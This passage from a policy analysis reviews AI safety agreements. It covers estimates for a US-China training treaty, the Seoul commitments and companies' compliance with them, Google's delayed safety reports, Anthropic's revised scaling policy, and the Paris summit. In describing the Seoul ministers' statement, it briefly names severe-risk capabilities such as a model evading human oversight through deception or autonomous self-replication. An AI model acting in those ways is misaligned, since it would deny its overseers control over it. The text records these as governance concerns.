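The most careful attempt to estimate the odds of a serious agreement is *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, which Oliver Guest of the think tank Rethink Priorities wrote in 2023, before Britain announced the summit. Guest considered one demanding kind of agreement, which he called CHARTS (Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards). It would ban companies and governments from carrying out training runs likely to produce a powerful system with goals its makers did not intend. Since nobody can know in advance which runs would do so, regulators would rely on proxies such as the size of the run. Inspectors and mechanisms built into chips would check compliance, and members would keep advanced chips away from countries that had not joined. The agreement would have to include the United States and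 China.

Guest (2023) thought governments would not accept such costs unless something changed first. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* defined a risk awareness moment as a point after which concern about extreme AI risks is so high among the relevant people that "extreme measures to reduce these risks become possible, though not inevitable". An extreme measure is one that was politically unthinkable before, or very expensive, or both. An AI accident, a book or a speech could trigger such a moment, or opinion could shift gradually.

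Guest estimated about a 90 per cent chance that CHARTS would need such a moment among the policy elite of at least one of the two countries, and about a 60 per cent chance that it would need one among the general public. One frightened country might be enough, because it could offer concessions on unrelated issues to get the other to join.

Awareness alone would not produce an agreement. Governments might be unable to act in time, particularly if AI systems were already close to being dangerous when the alarming event came. People who come to appreciate the risks may also come to appreciate the benefits and decide that the risk is worth taking. And two governments that both want a limit on training may each hold back from agreeing to one for fear that the other will cheat, which is the prisoners' dilemma again.

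Guest thought the most practical format for an agreement was for the United States and its allies to agree informally on what they wanted, and then negotiate with China. He considered an agreement led by a third country unpromising, because there was no good way to make Washington or Beijing join against their interests. If they thought an agreement was in their interests, they would presumably make it themselves. This is a reason not to expect a British-led summit series to produce something like CHARTS, although Guest did not rule out third-country leadership for less demanding agreements.

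Guest then estimated the chances of progress, assuming that policy elites and the public in both countries have had such a moment and that at least ten experienced people are working full time to promote an agreement. He thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the United States and some allies would settle on a common position, and a 70 per cent chance that serious talks with China would follow. Together these give about a 40 per cent chance of serious talks. Both estimates were his own judgement, because he had looked hard for data on how often proposed agreements come about and found none.

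Guest had better evidence on how long negotiations take. He calculated the average time for each of five groups of past agreements, then weighted the groups by how relevant they seemed.

| Group of past agreements | Weight | Average time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements for richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
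| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average is 4.5 years, or about 3.3 without the safeguards agreements. Their figure also covers a slightly different period, from when a country joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to when its safeguards agreement comes into force. Guest expected fear to make negotiators move faster than usual, but he expected the difficulty of verifying AI agreements to slow them down. His final estimate was about four years from the moment of awareness to a signed text, with a 90 per cent range of two to eight. He was about 70 per cent confident that countries would be following the agreement, formally or informally, within six months of signing.

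He recommended less demanding work in the meantime. His strongest recommendation was to develop ways to monitor the use of computing power. He also favoured building consensus among American and Chinese experts about the danger, an aim that Bengio's report fits. He suggested that governments might build trust by keeping smaller promises first. On the eve of the summit, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) called meetings between people from different countries a promising way to reduce large-scale risks. Guest therefore saw value in gatherings like Bletchley but did not expect them to produce a treaty on their own.

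### How long that moment might take

Guest left open whether a risk awareness moment would come early enough. *How long will reaching a Risk Awareness Moment and CHARTS agreement take?*, a follow-up written under the Bristol AI Safety Centre, tried to answer that question. It listed reasons for and against thinking the moment had already arrived, weighted each, and combined them in an online estimating tool.

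The estimated chance that American policy elites were already having their moment was 44 per cent, with a range of 35 to 53 per cent. The evidence in favour included warnings from respected scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Senate testimony by the heads of AI companies, while the evidence against was the lack of political appetite for anything as drastic as CHARTS. For China the estimate was 57 per cent in the main text and 54 per cent in the summary. Chinese diplomats had spoken at the United Nations about keeping humans in control of AI, and Beijing had already regulated algorithms, but China also had reason to catch up with the West before accepting limits. If the moment had not yet come, the estimated chance of it arriving by 2026 was 60 per cent.

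The estimate covered only officials and technical experts. The author left out the public because a study of 1,779 American policy issues found that ordinary citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on policy, though other researchers dispute that result. If the study is right, the 78 per cent support for a global watchdog matters much less than campaigners supposed.

The author guessed that negotiations would take one or two years, but the calculation used Guest's figure of four. It added six to twelve months for building a working inspection system, so a moment in 2026 would lead to a working agreement in about 2031.

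The window could close before then. The author thought it 60 to 80 per cent likely that economies would become too dependent on AI to regulate it, perhaps two years before transformative AI arrived. Transformative AI here means software that could raise world economic growth above 20 per cent a year. A review of published forecasts gave 2045 as the middle estimate, which would leave more than a decade to spare. But the earliest tenth of the forecasts put it at 2025 or sooner, in which case the window would have closed by 2023. The author doubted the short timelines and concluded that there was "at least a 40% chance" of enough time.

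That final figure is a judgment rather than the result of a formula, and it rests mostly on the belief that transformative AI is not close. A reader who disagrees about that can discard most of the rest. The moment is also hard to identify because, by definition, it makes extreme measures possible but not certain. If governments do nothing drastic, an observer can't tell whether they were never alarmed or were alarmed and decided not to act. At Bletchley, for example, governments warned of "catastrophic" harm and took no drastic step.

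### Where the later record could decide

The first disagreement that later events could settle was about what the summits should cover. Sunak expected a series of safety summits, while many of his critics wanted a broader programme. Meltzer and Triolo thought that staying focused on safety would be "key to its success", but already saw that this was difficult when governments also wanted to discuss innovation and inclusion. The title, programme and declaration of each later summit would be evidence of whether the series had kept that focus.

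The effect of elections was also uncertain. A regime in Krasner's sense should survive a change of government in one of its members. Sunak spoke as though the collaboration could last for generations, but he had to face an election within about fourteen months. By October 2024 Labour had replaced his government and supported the work, so Meltzer and Triolo judged that the process appeared to have survived. They were less sure about the United States, where the Republican platform promised to revoke President Biden's order on AI. They called the November 2024 election a "major inflection point" for American participation. The British handover was the easier case because Labour did not oppose the previous government's policy on this subject.

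Optimists also expected companies to do a good deal before any law required it. Sunak chose to start without legislation, and OpenAI's leaders described voluntary steps as the first stage on the way to an international agency. Sceptics thought companies would give in to commercial pressure whenever safety became expensive. An observer could test these views by checking whether companies published what they had promised on time, whether government testers got access to models before release, and whether any company delayed or withheld a model under its own safety rules when a competitor was ready to launch.

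## What governments and companies promised in Seoul, and what they kept

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies made promises specific enough to test those hopes for voluntary action. Sixteen AI companies agreed to publish, before the next summit in Paris, a document stating which risks they would refuse to accept and what they would do if a model posed them. Governments also made promises in Seoul, but vaguer ones.

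### What the governments signed

On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed the Seoul Declaration. The same ten countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea, had backed the statement on safety testing at Bletchley Park. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024), the leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". This was a broader agenda than at Bletchley six months earlier, which Sunak had limited to misuse and loss of control. The leaders merely "note" the companies' new commitments. They also annexed a statement of intent on safety science, which led to a network of national safety institutes.

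The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The signatories were a far broader group than the leaders' one and included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The statement's passages on safety were more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. The ministers named two abilities that could make a model a severe risk. The first was the ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The second was the ability to evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, by deceiving people, or by "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without permission.

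The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". Safeguards become necessary once a model reaches such a threshold. For example, a threshold might be set at the ability to guide students with basic laboratory training through most of the steps of making a known pathogen. If tests showed that a new model could do this, the developer would have to show that its filters and access rules keep the help away from dangerous users, but the model would not be banned.

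The ministers wrote that they had the "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* went further, announcing that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and that countries would work together to determine where risks became severe. A year and a half later, each company was still using thresholds it had written for itself.

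China signed neither text. The UK government wrote in a note to editors that Chinese officials, academics and companies had attended in person and joined the second day's discussions on safety. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also reported that China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so not signing in Seoul was a step backwards on participation. Brazil had also supported the declaration but did not sign the Ministerial Statement.

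### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May. The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Cohere, G42, IBM, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not been part of the Bletchley statement on testing. Magic and Nvidia from the United States and 01.AI and MiniMax from China joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that officials added organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

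The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI laws and policies. It has an introduction, some definitions and eight numbered clauses, which give the companies considerable discretion.

| Clause | What the company promises | Room it has |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | It decides when to take account of outside evaluators |
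| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to check how close each model is | It chooses the thresholds, and consults its home government "as appropriate" |
| III | To explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | It chooses the safeguards |
| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, including not developing or deploying it | It judges whether its own safeguards are good enough |
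| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | No minimum amount |
| VI | To assign responsibilities and resources, and to review its internal governance | No outside audit |
| VII | To be open with the public about how it is carrying out clauses I to VI | It may withhold what would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | It may answer that none are |

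In the introduction, the companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the French summit to show how they were meeting these clauses. They also affirmed existing good practices, such as hiring people to look for weaknesses by attacking their models and reporting publicly what each model can and cannot do. All of this applies only to frontier AI.

Clause IV is the most demanding. If a model reaches a threshold, the company may carry on only if it judges that safeguards would keep the remaining risk below that threshold. "In the extreme", the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not do this. For example, the developer of the model that can guide students through making a pathogen might call that ability intolerable and add a filter. If expert testers cannot get round the filter, the developer can release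 the model. If they keep getting round it, the developer has to hold the model back, and if it also cannot protect its own copy from thieves, it should stop developing the model. The clause makes no exception for when a rival is about to launch something similar.

Another sentence in the introduction weakens this by letting companies change their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" because the science is still developing, provided that they publish the changes and their reasons. A strict reader would take this to allow only new methods for reaching the same result. But the promise to stop is in paragraph IV, so a company could also take the sentence as permission to drop it.

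The promise to publish safety frameworks had little depth, in Downs and colleagues' sense, for signatories that already had them. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and according to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. British officials acknowledged this by writing that developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so". Companies like Amazon and Naver had to write new frameworks to keep the promise.

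On the day of the announcement, Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the companies' commitment was perhaps the best possible short of every company adopting a specific policy. But he worried that people mostly noticed which companies had a framework and paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them.

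There was already reason to worry about whether companies would comply. Computer Weekly noted that four big developers had agreed around the time of the Bletchley summit to let the British institute test their models before release, but that three had not yet given it access by late April 2024, according to Politico. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and were a "historic first".

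### Who published a framework

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, keeps the most useful public record, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists the signatories. METR is not neutral, because it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and it warns that listing a document is not an endorsement. The table groups the twenty signatories as METR does.

| Status on METR's list | First sixteen signatories | Later signatories |
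|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published some other document | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Ten of the first sixteen companies kept the central promise, or twelve of all twenty. The total rises to fourteen if IBM and Samsung count. METR lists those two separately because IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices rather than writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's safety framework covers AI that runs on its devices. This seems right, since the companies had promised frameworks "focused on severe risks". None of the three Chinese signatories had published such a framework.

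The number also depends on the date of the count. An earlier version of METR's list has eleven published frameworks, or ten without xAI's, which was marked as a draft. That version probably best shows where companies stood around the Paris deadline of 10 February 2025. It lists no framework from Nvidia, which published slightly late.

METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks by March 2025, and twelve again that December. The GovAI researchers Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also counted twelve in spring 2026, Anthropic and eleven others. An update to the International AI Safety Report, described in MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025), found that the number had more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. If so, about five companies had a framework when the year began, and nearly all the growth took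 place in its first three months. That is good evidence that the Paris deadline made companies publish. The companies that ignored it faced no penalty, and none of them seems to have published a framework since Nvidia did.

These totals don't measure the quality of the frameworks. An independent observer tried to assess it with the Seoul Commitment Tracker, a website launched as the deadline arrived, which gave each company a report card. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) instead records which of nine elements each of the twelve policies contains. The table lists the December 2025 results beside the closest Seoul clause for each element.

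| Element | Nearest clause | Policies with it | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing that brings out a model's full abilities | I | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| When and how often to test | I | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Capability thresholds | II | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Protection of model weights | III | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | III | 12 | None |
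| Conditions for halting deployment | IV | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | IV | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Plans to update the policy | V | 12 | None |
| Accountability | VI | 12 | None |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it without the developer's safeguards. Six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They were also the only ones with conditions for halting both deployment and development, as clause IV calls for. By this stricter measure, six of the twenty signatories had written the framework they had promised.

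Even this overstates the strength of some of the documents, because METR recorded whether an element was present, not how firmly the company had committed to it. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical threats if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. The policy bars OpenAI from deploying such a model until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. xAI, by contrast, describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Cohere concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are real harms, but few of which are what the ministers in Seoul meant by severe risk.

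The companies followed the ministers more closely on weapons than on loss of control. Eleven of the twelve policies cover biological or chemical threats in some form. Only Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver and xAI list misalignment, autonomous replication or loss of control by name, and Microsoft comes close with "advanced autonomy". Several others cover AI that speeds up AI research, a related but different danger.

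### The complaint against Google

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, claiming that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Fortune (2025) reported in April that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. On 3 April a Google product director, Tulsee Doshi, told the news site TechCrunch that the company had run safety tests but had released the model as an "experiment", and that a report would follow with the full launch. Days earlier, though, Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

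Google published a short model card, a document describing a model and its tests, 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. TIME reported that a 17-page document detailing specific evaluations followed on 28 April. In it, Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. Google also mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

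On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter from about 60 British parliamentarians to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind (*Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2025). The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and cited clause VIII of the Seoul commitments. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for safety reports, and say which agencies and outside groups test each model, and when.

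In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company was keeping its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. The spokesperson said Google's models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute (the renamed safety institute), and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute and with outside groups including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that the institute received it only after the public release.

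The parliamentarians' case was strongest on Clause VIII. Google had promised to explain how outsiders were involved in assessing risk, but for five months its only public description of them was "third-party external testers". The parliamentarians' other points were weaker. The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing test results, so a gap of three to five weeks is hard to call a clear breach. Google also did not have to let the British institute test the model first, because companies need only consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Britain was not Google's "home government" either, since the commitments define that by the location of a company's headquarters.

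Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. According to TIME, xAI had still not published one for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. Nolan reported that OpenAI also decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", since the company's own reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul definition supports OpenAI's reasoning, because the commitments cover only models that match or exceed the best. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, said that his group had chosen Google because Google DeepMind is based in London.

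Nobody had the authority to rule on the complaint. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but by early 2025 the press was reporting that the government had delayed its AI regulation plans to stay closer to the Trump administration.

### Anthropic and the promise to stop

Anthropic's original policy matched levels of ability with sets of safeguards, which it called AI Safety Levels. The company would pause if it could not put the next set in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that policy with version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following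 them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason was the prisoners' dilemma that Downs and colleagues described. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the others set the pace and the one that paused loses its influence. An executive told TIME that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

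The Seoul text says it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but Anthropic reported that its own thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, and the result was still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had added safeguards as a precaution, which was prudent, but the uncertainty weakened its case when it asked other companies and governments to do the same.

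The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. Suppose Anthropic trains a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, which is one of its thresholds, and cannot make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make that argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made a convincing case for safety, it will delay until it matches them. But if a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, Anthropic has not promised to delay, although Clause IV calls for a halt in all three situations.

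Read literally, version 3.0 falls short of clause IV in the one situation where stopping would hurt the company most. A defender could reply that the companies reserved the right to change their approaches if they published their reasons, as Anthropic did at length. This may well clear Anthropic of breaking the text. But on that reading, any signatory can give up clause IV by publishing an explanation, so the clause never bound anyone who no longer wanted to follow it.

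Anthropic's promise had long been weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund found an "escape clause" in a footnote to the old policy. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor on course to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version, from October 2024, extended it to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, so the exception for competitors was already in place when the Seoul commitments fell due in Paris. Other companies included similar caveats. Disclaimers in two of the frameworks published around the deadline led one critic to ask whether a company could abandon its promises whenever others did worse or its commercial interests required it.

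Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but ended up fairly positive about it. They thought a promise to pause gives a company a reason not to admit that a model has reached a threshold, and they had considered an actual pause unlikely anyway. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund preferred this honesty to a commitment that the company would not have followed. They still had serious objections. A pause would be a far stronger warning than publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable and releasing the model anyway. Outsiders review the reports only in limited circumstances, so Anthropic largely assesses itself. Many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and they might now weaken them without adding anything in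 return.

### Whether the promises mattered

Anthropic has revised its policy several times since February. The latest version listed in METR's *Published company policies* is 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, and it still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. So Anthropic, which wrote the first such framework, had not gone back to an unconditional promise to stop by late 2026.

The best argument that Seoul achieved something is that parts of the promise are now law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and New York's RAISE Act also requires one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. Williams and Freund describe the companies' voluntary frameworks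 as a foundation for these laws. Seoul does not deserve all the credit, since the three earliest frameworks came before it, but the summit spread the practice from a few American and British laboratories to companies in Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Critics could also quote the promise, and Google disclosed more about its testers after the parliamentarians did so.

Anthropic says its framework led it to build better filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons, and that it switched on its third level of safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. Anthropic is not an impartial judge of its own policy, but the safeguards exist and outsiders can test them.

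Sceptics can point to the same documents. Six signatories published no framework and faced no consequences. The companies set their own thresholds, and the new laws mostly let them continue to. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

Downs and colleagues would have expected roughly this pattern. Most signatories published a framework, which takes little effort. Halting a model while a rival launches one would be a much larger sacrifice, and the Seoul signatories set up no inspector or penalty to enforce it. Their promise to publish partly passes the delivery test, because it had a date and METR could check it. The promise to halt fails even if a company one day keeps it, because outsiders could confirm that only by knowing what the company found in its private tests and whether it moved the threshold afterwards.

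## Paris, February 2025, and the refusal of the US and UK to sign

The companies that made promises in Seoul had to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, which France held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Governments spent most of the Paris summit on subjects other than frontier risk, although the Seoul deadline had made it seem the natural place to check progress on that risk. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the main text.

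### What GovAI hoped for

A month before the summit, Dennis and colleagues proposed three criteria for its success in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. Participants should secure the future of the summit series, bring in senior people from both the United States and China, and show progress on the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul.

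For the first criterion, they wanted a focused agenda, a regular timetable and an open way of choosing hosts. They thought six to nine months between summits made sense because AI was improving so fast, but admitted that presidents and prime ministers would struggle to attend that often. They said a country with frontier companies has more influence over those companies, but letting only such countries host would exclude most of the world. They suggested pairing a host that has frontier companies with one that doesn't.

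They were least sure of the second criterion, because nobody knew how the incoming Trump administration would treat the series and China had not signed the Seoul texts. They advised the hosts to put national security on the agenda alongside safety, since the new administration spoke in those terms. They also hoped that Chinese companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance would join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. China saw itself as a founding member of the series, but not of Western-led bodies such as the G7. The United Nations was poorly suited to negotiating detailed technical agreements between great powers.

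They asked for less on the third criterion. "Simply locking in previous commitments may be more important than further strengthening them," they wrote, because pressing too hard during a change of US president might drive participants away.

Velasco, another GovAI researcher, argued in *The AI Summit Series* that the summits had already become too broad. She proposed that they concentrate on the most capable models, include companies and civil society, and tie their agenda to the work of the safety institutes. She reasoned that ministers and chief executives already had the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and several UN and OECD meetings on AI to attend, and would skip a summit that offered nothing different. Those who did come could not engage seriously with five subjects in two days. She also argued that broad declarations would accumulate until nobody could keep track of them, and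 that a poorer host would find it harder to build on its predecessor's work.

Velasco accepted that a broad agenda draws attention to neglected subjects and lets people discuss how they connect. Her case against one depends mainly on whether other forums already cover the rest of AI policy. If they do, a session on jobs in Paris duplicates work the G20 could do, but a session on frontier risk does not. This argument is unlikely to persuade readers who think frontier risk is exaggerated, because they would see little value in a forum devoted to it.

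### France's five themes

By the time these researchers were writing, France had already renamed the event the AI Action Summit and divided the work into five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. "Public interest AI" means models, data and tools that are built for general benefit and that anyone can use. Safety was one part of the trust theme. The program also included two "Science Days", a "Cultural Weekend" and dozens of side events. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, compared with about 150 guests at Bletchley.

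The French presented the change as a question of who benefits from AI and who controls it. The summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* called for systems that "serve everyone", come under inclusive governance and "preserve our sovereignty". Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy, wrote there that the summit would focus on the future of societies that AI was about to transform. Macron told the delegates that "we do not want any subjugation" and asked for fair and open access to AI for the whole planet, according to Anadolu Agency's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025). If a handful of American and Chinese companies own the best models, a country without one may reasonably worry more about dependence than about a pandemic that a future model might help to cause.

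France also openly sought investment. In a background note issued three days before the summit, the French presidency (Élysée, 2025) described an "assertive European attractiveness strategy" and a coalition of companies that would make Europe a source of international AI champions. The organisers hoped the event would make Europe a credible contender in an industry that the United States and China dominated, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

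Dennis and colleagues had still described safety as a core component of the summit. But in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had "excised" discussions of risk rather than merely giving them lower priority. Participating organisations hurriedly arranged presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio's team had published less than two weeks earlier, was given a back room. From the opening address onwards, delegates heard that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Ó hÉigeartaigh also found discussion of present harms "notably muted", so the critics who had wanted Bletchley to focus less on extinction and more on bias did not get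 what they wanted either.

### The Statement beside the Bletchley Declaration

The summit's main text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the final version with its list of signatories. One of the statement's six numbered paragraphs concerns safety.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Paris Statement (2025) |
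|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | The main concern | Not mentioned |
| Worst outcomes | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No comparable phrase |
| Misuse | Particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Neither mentioned as a danger |
| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Not mentioned |
| False information | Mentioned among other risks | The only specific risk in the safety paragraph |
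| Developers | Have "a particularly strong responsibility" to make their models safe | Governments "note the voluntary commitments" from earlier summits |
| Shared science | A common scientific understanding of the risks | A planned UN scientific panel, and no mention of Bengio's report |
| Inequality, work and energy | Brief passages on benefits and everyday risks | Most of the text |
| Next meeting | Another summit in 2024 | Four other events, but no further summit in the series |

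The statement's paragraph on safety is three sentences long. The governments wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety" and praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety. They then promised to keep addressing the risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. A government could keep that promise by running a campaign against fake videos. Elsewhere, "safe" appears in lists of adjectives, between "ethical" and "secure", and safety is one item in a list that runs from sustainable development to linguistic diversity.

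In the longer passages, the governments said they wanted to narrow digital divides, avoid market concentration and help developing countries build their own AI capacity. They announced a platform to support public interest AI and a network of observatories on AI and jobs, and noted that a summit had discussed AI and energy for the first time. The platform and the observatories are more concrete than the safety paragraph, because people can check whether they exist.

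In Krasner's terms, this was a change in principles, and the summit series failed the agenda test here. The Paris signatories praised the Bletchley meeting but neither repeated nor withdrew its warning of catastrophic harm.

Hardly anyone could have changed the text during the summit. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is the version that officials circulated to EU governments on 7 February, and its safety paragraph is identical to the final one. The only substantive change was to a sentence in the governance paragraph, where governments had originally written that they had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final version they merely take note of discussions in other forums. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025),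 all the EU delegations had voted by the evening of 6 February to endorse the Statement, so reopening it in Paris would have meant asking 27 governments again.

### Who signed

Accounts differ on the number of signatories. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), issued on the summit's last day, has 73 numbered entries but lists Estonia twice, which leaves 57 countries and 15 organisations, including the United Nations, the OECD and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. A later list includes Cambodia, which makes 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Press reports of 60 or 61 countries probably count the organisations as states.

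About twice as many countries signed the Paris statement as had supported the Bletchley Declaration. China signed, after staying out of both Seoul texts, and so did India, which co-chaired the summit. Brazil returned as well. But six of the 28 Bletchley countries are missing from the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is unclear whether the first four refused to sign or never got round to it.

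The Statement was easier for China to accept than the Seoul texts. The signatories reaffirmed plans for a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance at the United Nations, where China participates fully, and did not mention testing models with like-minded governments. The hosts had also given China a good deal of attention. Macron and Xi Jinping issued a joint declaration on AI in May 2024, and Bouverot visited Beijing that November.

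### The American refusal

The United States declined to give reasons for not signing, according to the Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors. The closest it came to an explanation was Vice President JD Vance's speech on the second day, which did not mention the Statement. Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) has a transcript.

Vance began by saying he would talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which he described as the name of an earlier conference. He said American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He also said that American systems would stay free of ideological bias and that the administration would ensure AI created jobs rather than replaced workers.

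Much of the speech criticized Europe. Vance attacked the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and its data protection law. He said the cost of complying with the data protection law had led some small firms to block European users. He had heard that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and said that the United States "cannot and will not accept that". He also argued that when a "massive incumbent" wants safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or protect the company from smaller competitors.

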